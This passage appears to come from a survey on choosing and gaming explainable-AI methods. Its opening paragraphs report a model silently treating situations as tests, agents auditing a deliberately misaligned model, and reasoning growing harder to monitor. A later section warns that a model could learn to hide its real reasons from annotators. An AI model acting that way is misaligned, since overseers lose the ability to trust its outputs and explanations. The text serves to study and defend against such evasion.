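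This training does not directly reward true or readable descriptions, so the researchers checked the descriptions in other ways. For three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative during training, for instance about a user's occupation when the conversation contained clues to it. Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, the descriptions revealed cases where the model treated a situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. The researchers corroborated such findings with other interpretability methods and by varying the prompts.

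They also gave the tool to AI agents asked to find out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the tool did better than those using baseline methods, and could succeed without seeing the misaligned model's training data. Success at this task shows that the descriptions are useful, though some of their details may still be wrong. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, similarly favours working directly on practical problems over reverse-engineering whole networks.

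Accurate reconstruction has a similar weakness. The two language models could develop a private code, in which a phrase stands for something no human reader would guess. The description could also include invented details that the second model has learned to ignore. If paraphrasing the description made the reconstruction much worse, that would expose a code, and deleting one claim at a time would show which claims carry information. But information may be present in the model without affecting its behavior. One could test whether it has an effect by changing "nurse" to "teacher" in the description, putting the reconstructed numbers into the model and seeing whether its answer changes to suit a teacher.

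Simpler tools read out single concepts. The Jacobian lens translates a layer's activations (the numbers it computes) into words, using their average effect on later computation. For a question about the capital of the country where Mount Fuji stands, a good lens should show "Japan" at a middle layer, although neither the question nor the answer contains that word. Researchers can use such questions to check part of a lens's output against a known answer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report as a preliminary result that an improved version, which discards noisy groups of activations, finds such intermediate concepts more reliably.

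Demand for tools that inspect a model's internal activity is growing because written reasoning may become less informative. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey concludes that improving, evaluating and deploying monitors of internal activity has become more urgent.

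Such monitors have to be very reliable because serious problems are rare. Suppose 10 out of a million conversations involve serious misconduct by the model, and a monitor detects 9 of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would raise about 10,000 false alarms along with the 9 real ones, so each alarm would need a second check by another method before anyone acted on it.

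## How software chooses an explanation method

The best explanation method varies with the model and the task, so a careful user would have to test many methods on their own model. Several research groups have built software to do this. The idea comes from automated machine learning (AutoML), in which a program trains many models with different settings and keeps the one that predicts best. AutoML can compare predictions with correct labels, but a program that selects explanation methods seldom has correct explanations to compare with. It has to optimise imperfect measurements instead, such as infidelity or comprehensiveness.

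### The common procedure

Most of these systems follow the same steps:

1. Read the model's architecture and the type of data.
2. Discard the methods that cannot run on them or that give the wrong kind of explanation.
3. Generate explanations for a sample of inputs with each remaining method.
4. Score the explanations and combine the scores into a selection objective, the number to maximise.
5. Change the method's settings, such as the number of altered copies LIME makes, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the time runs out.
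6. Return a ranking of methods, each with its best settings.

Step 5 can take a very long time. Five settings with ten possible values each give 100,000 combinations, too many to try one by one. Many systems therefore use Bayesian optimisation, which uses the scores so far to predict which settings are worth trying next. Step 4 affects the result most, because the selection objective defines what "best" means.

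### AutoXAI and its weighted sum

According to Cugny and colleagues, nobody had automated the whole procedure before their system, AutoXAI, in 2022. The user first picks a question from a list, such as why the model made a prediction, and a type of explanation, such as a score for each feature. AutoXAI uses the answers to filter methods and metrics. The user also gives each property q a weight w_q, and AutoXAI looks for the settings that maximise

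A = (1/c) Σ over q of w_q × s_q

where c is the number of properties and s_q is the score on property q, rescaled so that a metric with large numbers does not dominate.

In their main example, a physician wants to know which of a patient's measurements influenced a network's prediction of how diabetes will progress. The weights are 1 for stability, 2 for faithfulness and .5 for brevity. AutoXAI ranked LIME with a single feature first, with an objective of

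(1 × .727 + 2 × .833 + .5 × 1.351) / 3 = 1.023

The smallest of the three weights decides this result. The last column of the table shows the objective when brevity counts for nothing.

| LIME explanation | Stability | Faithfulness | Brevity | Objective, brevity weight .5 | Objective, brevity weight 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 feature | .727 | .833 | 1.351 | 1.023 | .798 |
| 3 features | .703 | .991 | .745 | 1.019 | .895 |
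| 5 features | .682 | 1.068 | .139 | .963 | .939 |

Without the weight on brevity, the order reverses. The three-feature explanation overtakes the one-feature explanation when the brevity weight falls to about .48, and the five-feature explanation ranks first below about .22. Hardly any physician could say whether brevity deserves a weight of .5 or .45, so which explanation ranks first is close to arbitrary. Cugny and colleagues suggest that the physician look at explanations of all three lengths before choosing. On their second dataset, which records whether patients have diabetes, the weights hardly matter, because the one-feature LIME explanation scores best or ties for best on every property among the six candidates they list.

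The rescaling also makes each score depend on the other candidates. Brevity is the number of features, but each extra feature lowers the score by .303 points on the first dataset and .407 on the second. AutoXAI sets the scale from earlier results in the same search, so the penalty depends on the lengths already tried. If the penalty on the first dataset had been .28, the three-feature explanation would have ranked first. A few more candidates of unusual length could therefore have changed the recommendation, even with every explanation in the table unchanged.

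LIME beat KernelSHAP on the first dataset mainly because of its faithfulness scores. Cugny and colleagues suspect that the network made little use of interactions between features, but the metric may also favour LIME. AutoXAI measured infidelity with small random changes to the input. If a model's output is 2x and a patient's x is at its average, the Shapley value of x is 0. When x falls by 0.1, the output falls by 0.2. A slope of 2 predicts this change exactly, but a Shapley value of 0 predicts no change. The metric would then penalise an accurate Shapley value because it measures x's contribution relative to the average, not the effect of a small change in x. A search that maximises the metric would therefore favour methods that report slopes.

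Time also limits the search. Each measurement of LIME's stability takes 488 seconds, so the 25 rounds of search in the example would have taken over three hours. The faster version takes 1.2 seconds per measurement, or half a minute in total, which makes the search feasible on a laptop. But its scores are more variable, which matters because the top two rows of the table differ by only .004.

AutoXAI can also select example-based explanations. In a second case, the manager of a chat service wants to know what kinds of message a spam filter gets wrong, and AutoXAI compares methods that pick out typical messages. Each method's score combines how well the chosen messages represent the others, how much they differ from one another and how few there are. A clustering method called k-medoids scored highest, with .483 for a set of 16 messages, against .466 for the runner-up. The filter's predictions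 were used only to separate the messages it had classified correctly from those it had not before the methods were applied, so none of the three measures tests faithfulness to the filter.

### Detecting the architecture

In AutoXAI's diabetes example, the software chooses between only two methods, both of which need only the model's outputs. *PnPXAI* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that chooses from many more. It traces the operations in a neural network, detects whether they include convolutional, recurrent or transformer parts, and looks up the architecture and data type in a compatibility table. For instance, the table offers GradCAM for images and time series but not for text.

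The table records whether a method runs, but a method can run and still work poorly. For example, the table lists LRP for transformers, where the quality of LRP depends on the propagation rules. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* that standard explanation methods work poorly when inputs are highly correlated, a problem that inspecting the architecture would not reveal. The table also seems incomplete. It lists only LIME and KernelSHAP for tabular data, but Kim and colleagues also apply integrated gradients and LRP to a table of 79 features from patients' records.

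PnPXAI then tries a grid of settings for each method. By default it maximises a metric called ABPC, which Kim and colleagues describe as a measure of faithfulness that doesn't require a known right answer. The paper they cite for ABPC is about demographic parity, a fairness criterion, so it doesn't clarify exactly what the search maximises.

Kim and colleagues' main test used a network that detects liver tumours in CT scans. PnPXAI found 14 applicable methods and tuned each one for ABPC. They then compared the attributions with masks that medical centres had drawn, measuring the share of the total attribution that fell inside the mask and how many of the highest-scoring pixels did. Both measures improved for most methods after tuning. The gains were largest for LIME and KernelSHAP, where the most important setting was how to divide the image into regions.

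This is better evidence than a higher ABPC would be, because the search never used the masks. But Kim and colleagues counted both the tumour and the healthy liver as correct, reasoning that the network might recognise a tumour from the shape of the surrounding tissue. A map that covered the healthy liver evenly and missed the tumour would therefore get a perfect score. Sarpong and Commey point out that even a perfect match with a mask would not establish faithfulness.

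The kind of mask can matter too. *Unpacking the Evaluators* (2026) reports that the best-supported combination of mask and metric uses bounding boxes for GradCAM but object boundaries for integrated gradients. A system that scores every method against one kind of mask may give some methods an advantage unrelated to faithfulness.

In a second test, a network predicted which intensive-care patients would develop acute kidney injury within a week. All four explanation methods ranked measures of creatinine and kidney filtration, both known markers of the condition, among the top five features. Kim and colleagues take this as support for both the explanations and the model. That reasoning is circular, since they trust the explanations for ranking the known markers highly and then trust the model because the explanations rank those markers highly. They also report that ABPC was highest for the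 two methods that best identified the markers. With four methods, the same two would lead both rankings by chance one time in six.

Kim and colleagues also surveyed 31 researchers and developers, who rated the automatic recommendation of methods 4.13 out of 5 and the tuning of settings 3.94. The survey measured satisfaction with the software, not whether the recommended explanations were right. Of the 27 participants who had used explanation methods before, 70% said that explanations were hard to trust. Convenient software could lead them to trust explanations more without giving them better reasons to do so.

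### Combining faithfulness and plausibility

In *o-MEGA*, Kriš, Kopčan and colleagues (2025) built a system that chooses an explanation method for a fact-checking model. The model matches a social media post with a claim that fact-checkers have already examined, and the explanation shows which words made the two texts similar. Five annotators marked the words that justified each match, and the team kept the 512 pairs where a majority agreed. The faithfulness score combines comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and the plausibility score combines measures of overlap with the annotators' marks. The table shows six of the eleven methods.

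| | Faithfulness | Plausibility | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | .963 | .675 | .819 |
| Gradient SHAP (Grad-SHAP) | .967 | .627 | .797 |
| Saliency | .966 | .621 | .794 |
| LIME | .962 | .599 | .781 |
| Input times gradient | .935 | .497 | .716 |
| Conservative LRP | .927 | .354 | .641 |

Kriš and colleagues recommend occlusion for balancing the two properties. But faithfulness varies by only .04 across the eleven methods and plausibility by .32, so equal weights leave the decision almost entirely to plausibility. If w is the weight on faithfulness, occlusion and Gradient SHAP tie when

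w × (.967 − .963) = (1 − w) × (.675 − .627)

which gives w = .92. A user who considers faithfulness nine times as important as plausibility would still get occlusion, the less faithful of the two.

That might be sensible if a difference of .004 in faithfulness is negligible, but Kriš and colleagues give no margin of error. They also give no score for a random ranking of the words, so a reader cannot tell whether .93 is a good result or close to chance. They say that occlusion's explanations are accessible to non-experts and that LRP's may confuse users, but their study included no users, and the plausibility score only measures overlap with the annotators' marks.

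Rescaling each property so that the worst of the eleven methods gets 0 and the best gets 1 would give the two properties equal ranges. Gradient SHAP would then score higher overall than occlusion when faithfulness has more than 60% of the weight. Leaving out conservative LRP before rescaling would raise that threshold to 68%, even though LRP came last on both properties and could not have been chosen.

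*Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo, 2025) combines ranks instead of scores, which avoids having to choose a scale. Gradient SHAP has the best average rank because it comes first on faithfulness and second on plausibility, while occlusion comes third and first. But ranks also depend on which methods are compared. Saliency is worse than Gradient SHAP on both properties, so there is no reason to choose it, yet removing it moves occlusion up to second on faithfulness and into a tie with Gradient SHAP on average rank.

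### Two searches with different answers

Kriš and colleagues also compared search strategies, some of which recommended saliency instead of occlusion. When o-MEGA combined faithfulness and plausibility into one number, all three strategies chose saliency, including an exhaustive search of 35 configurations. When it treated them as separate objectives, the exhaustive search chose occlusion, with a faithfulness of .957 and a plausibility of .646. Two evolutionary strategies chose saliency, with a faithfulness of .957 and a lower plausibility of .606.

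The two exhaustive searches probably conflict because they used different data or configurations, though Kriš and colleagues do not say so. Different weights cannot explain the conflict. Saliency ties with occlusion on faithfulness and scores lower on plausibility, so occlusion has the higher weighted average unless plausibility has zero weight. With equal weights, saliency averages .78, which matches the winning score of .784 in the single-number search, but occlusion averages .80. An exhaustive search over the same configurations and data would have chosen occlusion.

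The evolutionary strategies probably failed simply because they tested too few configurations. Each ran 14 trials, but 7 were duplicates, so each tested only 7 of the 35 configurations and may never have tried the best one for occlusion. The Bayesian strategy that Kriš and colleagues recommend took less than a third as long as the exhaustive search and found occlusion, but with settings that gave a plausibility of .622 instead of .646.

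The published scores are probably also too high. o-MEGA chooses the configuration that scores best on the annotated pairs, and Kriš and colleagues do not report testing it on other pairs. Suppose 35 configurations all have a true score of .60, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of .01. The highest of the 35 measured scores will, by chance, be about .62 on average, but the same configuration would average .60 on new data.

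### Starting from the user's question

The systems described so far start from a model. Vlases and Morrison (2026), in *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI*, start from what the user wants to know. People express their doubts in ordinary language, but most explanation software requires them to name a method. If ê is the method a user picks and E*(ω) is the set of methods that would resolve the user's uncertainty ω, the selection fails when

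ê ∉ E*(ω)

Someone who was denied a loan and wants to know how to get one next time needs a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have reversed the decision. A correct list of important features may not tell them what to change.

Vlases and Morrison propose using a language model to do the translation. In their example, Gemini 2.5 Flash sorts questions about medical images and passes each one to one of four agents, each of which runs a different explanation method. Users who already know which method they want can call it directly. Vlases and Morrison present only a design and report no test results. They leave to future work a comparison with ordinary software and the question of how often users choose badly.

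*An Ontology-Enabled Approach for User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations of AI Systems* (Chari, 2024) presents MetaExplainer, an earlier router built for questions about a diabetes dataset. It breaks a question into parts, delegates them to explanation methods and combines the results into an answer in ordinary language. Chari tested whether fine-tuned Llama models could identify the type of explanation required by each of 53 questions. A test this small gives only a rough estimate of accuracy. If a model got 90% right, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points.

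Routing finds the right type of explanation but doesn't ensure that the explanation is faithful. A user who asks which part of a scan mattered needs an attribution, but the system still has to choose between GradCAM and integrated gradients and find suitable settings. It could pass this task to a program like AutoXAI. Routing errors may also be hard to notice, since a user who gets a fluent answer to a slightly different question may not know that another method would have fitted better. The router could reduce this risk by naming the method and stating the question it answers. Vlases and Morrison suggest that it could also ask about the user's goal before choosing.

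*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) proposes using language models to explore many explanations instead of selecting one. Three agents generate explanations in different configurations, use them to make predictions and reflect on the results. The approach assumes that explanations that fit the outcomes well also improve the predictions. An explanation could pass this test of usefulness without describing how an existing model reached its output.

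### High scores without better explanations

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) showed how far a faithfulness score can rise when the explanations stay the same. The researchers wrapped a BERT classifier in a program that detects whether a text is complete, contains only the words in the explanation, or lacks those words. Complete texts go to the original classifier, so its predictions and explanations do not change. When the explanation's words are missing, the program assigns zero confidence to the originally predicted class, which gives the highest possible comprehensiveness score.

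On film reviews, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of attention weights from .18 to .89. It raised the score of random explanations from .01 to .65, well above LIME's .38 with the unwrapped classifier. A system that compared model-method pairs by comprehensiveness would therefore choose random explanations of the wrapped model over LIME explanations of the original.

An ordinary selection program does not change the model, so it could not produce this result by accident. The danger is greater when developers optimise the model and its explanations together, because training can then change how the model responds to altered inputs. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) warns of a similar problem with free-text explanations. If developers optimise faithfulness metrics alongside other metrics, a model could learn to explain itself faithfully except where human annotators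 would disapprove of its real reasons.

The settings of a metric can also decide which method wins. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, scored LRP, saliency and KernelSHAP by the area under a deletion curve, where lower is better. They varied how many pixels each step removes, what replaces them (two kinds of noise or a blur) and whether to normalise the attributions. Researchers commonly use all of these options, which give 18 combinations. On handwritten digits, saliency won when uniform noise replaced the pixels and LRP won when a blur did. On chest X-rays, Wickstrøm and colleagues could make any of the three methods win:

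| Settings chosen to favour | LRP | Saliency | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Saliency | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

Whoever sets up a selection program can often choose the winner by changing the metric's settings, without touching the explanation methods. A program that tuned the metric's settings together with the method's could do the same unintentionally. Changing the settings does not always change the winner, though. On ImageNet, saliency stayed first in all three attempts, and some of the winning margins are small.

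### Searching until the explanation suits

The person running the search may also have a stake in the result. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) describes three ways for a company to get an explanation it likes without changing the model. The company can switch methods, change a method's settings, or rerun a randomized method until it gives a convenient answer, and every explanation produced along the way can be technically correct.

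One example is a rejected loan applicant for whom several programs produce counterfactual explanations. One program changes only whether the applicant has a bank account, another changes only the amount of other investments, and a third changes all 14 features, including the applicant's sex. A lender could show whichever explanation is least likely to lead to a complaint. Automatic selection could make this choice look more respectable, since the lender could try different weights until its preferred explanation ranked first and then present it as the software's recommendation.

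Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *X-Hacking*, study a related search that changes the model instead of the explanation method. Many models can be about equally accurate but rely on different features. Let b be the accuracy of an ordinary reference model, and suppose an analyst wants its most important feature to look unimportant. X-hacking means choosing a model from the overlap of two sets:

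R = models with an accuracy of at least b

C = models in which the feature is not among the three most important

The experiments used 23 datasets, with a random forest as the reference model and Shapley values to rank the features. Ordinary AutoML software, which considered only accuracy, ran for an hour on each dataset. On about a third of the datasets, it found no model that was more accurate than the reference and gave the desired explanation. On another third, almost every model more accurate than the reference gave that explanation. Sharma and colleagues then ran a search that considered both accuracy and the explanation. It succeeded within an hour on 15 of the 23 datasets, taking less than six minutes on 14 of them.

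The success of X-hacking depends on redundant features, which also make rankings unstable when a model is retrained. In a longer experiment on 92 features, neither a directed nor a random search found a suitable model for 20 of them in 12 hours. Sharma and colleagues say they have no evidence that anyone has used X-hacking in practice.

An analyst can search for a model that happens to ignore a feature, then use its explanation to claim that the feature does not matter in the data. Faithfulness metrics would not expose this misleading claim, because the explanation can be perfectly faithful to the chosen model. An analyst who runs AutoML honestly can publish the same misleading claim by explaining only the most accurate model.

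### Safeguards

Fixing the selection objective in advance removes much of the user's freedom to search for a convenient answer. The intended use of the explanation should determine the metric, which the user should record along with the candidates, weights and settings before seeing any scores. Sharma and colleagues recommend registering analysis plans in advance, but warn that these must cover the full range of models and settings that AutoML can search. For o-MEGA, the user would have to specify in the plan whether to average raw scores or ranks, since occlusion or Gradient SHAP can be selected depending on that choice alone. A plan cannot correct a bad metric, but it lets outsiders see what the user decided beforehand.

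Evaluating the selected method on new inputs corrects for scores that were high by chance. To detect a fault in the metric itself, the user also needs a second measurement that the search did not maximise. This measurement should test the same claim as the first. For example, if the search maximised comprehensiveness, the user could measure comprehensiveness again with a different baseline value, rather than measuring sufficiency. PnPXAI's comparison with liver masks is a partial example of a second measurement, though it mainly tests plausibility.

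A ranking always has a winner, even if every method is poor, so adding random scores to the candidates would show whether any method is worth recommending. Planted-feature tests can also rule out candidates, although a method that passes may still explain natural predictions poorly. According to *AttributionLab* (2023), methods disagree even in synthetic environments where researchers know which features matter, so such tests can tell them apart.

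A system can report the trade-off curve (also called the Pareto front) instead of a single winner. The curve contains every candidate that no other candidate matches or beats on all properties. For o-MEGA, the curve has only two points, occlusion and Gradient SHAP, and the user can see that choosing occlusion over Gradient SHAP raises plausibility by .048 and lowers faithfulness by .004. AutoXAI's three LIME explanations are all on the curve for the first diabetes dataset, but only the one-feature explanation is on the curve for the second.

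The curve can also include compromises that a weighted sum would never select. If three methods score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (.45, .45) on two properties, one of the first two has the highest weighted sum under any weights, though many users might prefer the third. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for TinyML Edge Devices* (2026) applies this kind of selection to small devices, and *A Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Approach for the Selection of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) treats the choice as a decision with several criteria.

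Wickstrøm and colleagues suggest ranking the methods under every reasonable setting of the metric and averaging the ranks. Over their four image collections, LRP came first with .29 (lower is better) and KernelSHAP second with .31, while saliency had .41. The standard deviations ranged from .14 to .31, so the first two are practically tied. Averaging makes it harder to exploit a single setting, but it takes more computation, and someone still has to decide which settings and methods to include.

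An auditor with access to the data can also check afterwards for a selective search. Sharma and colleagues propose training many reasonable models and plotting a histogram of their explanations. A published explanation far in the tail would be consistent with X-hacking, though not proof of it. Auditors could apply the same check to explanation methods and their settings. If a lender's notice names a factor that hardly any reasonable method ranks highly, they could ask why the lender chose a method that ranks it highly.
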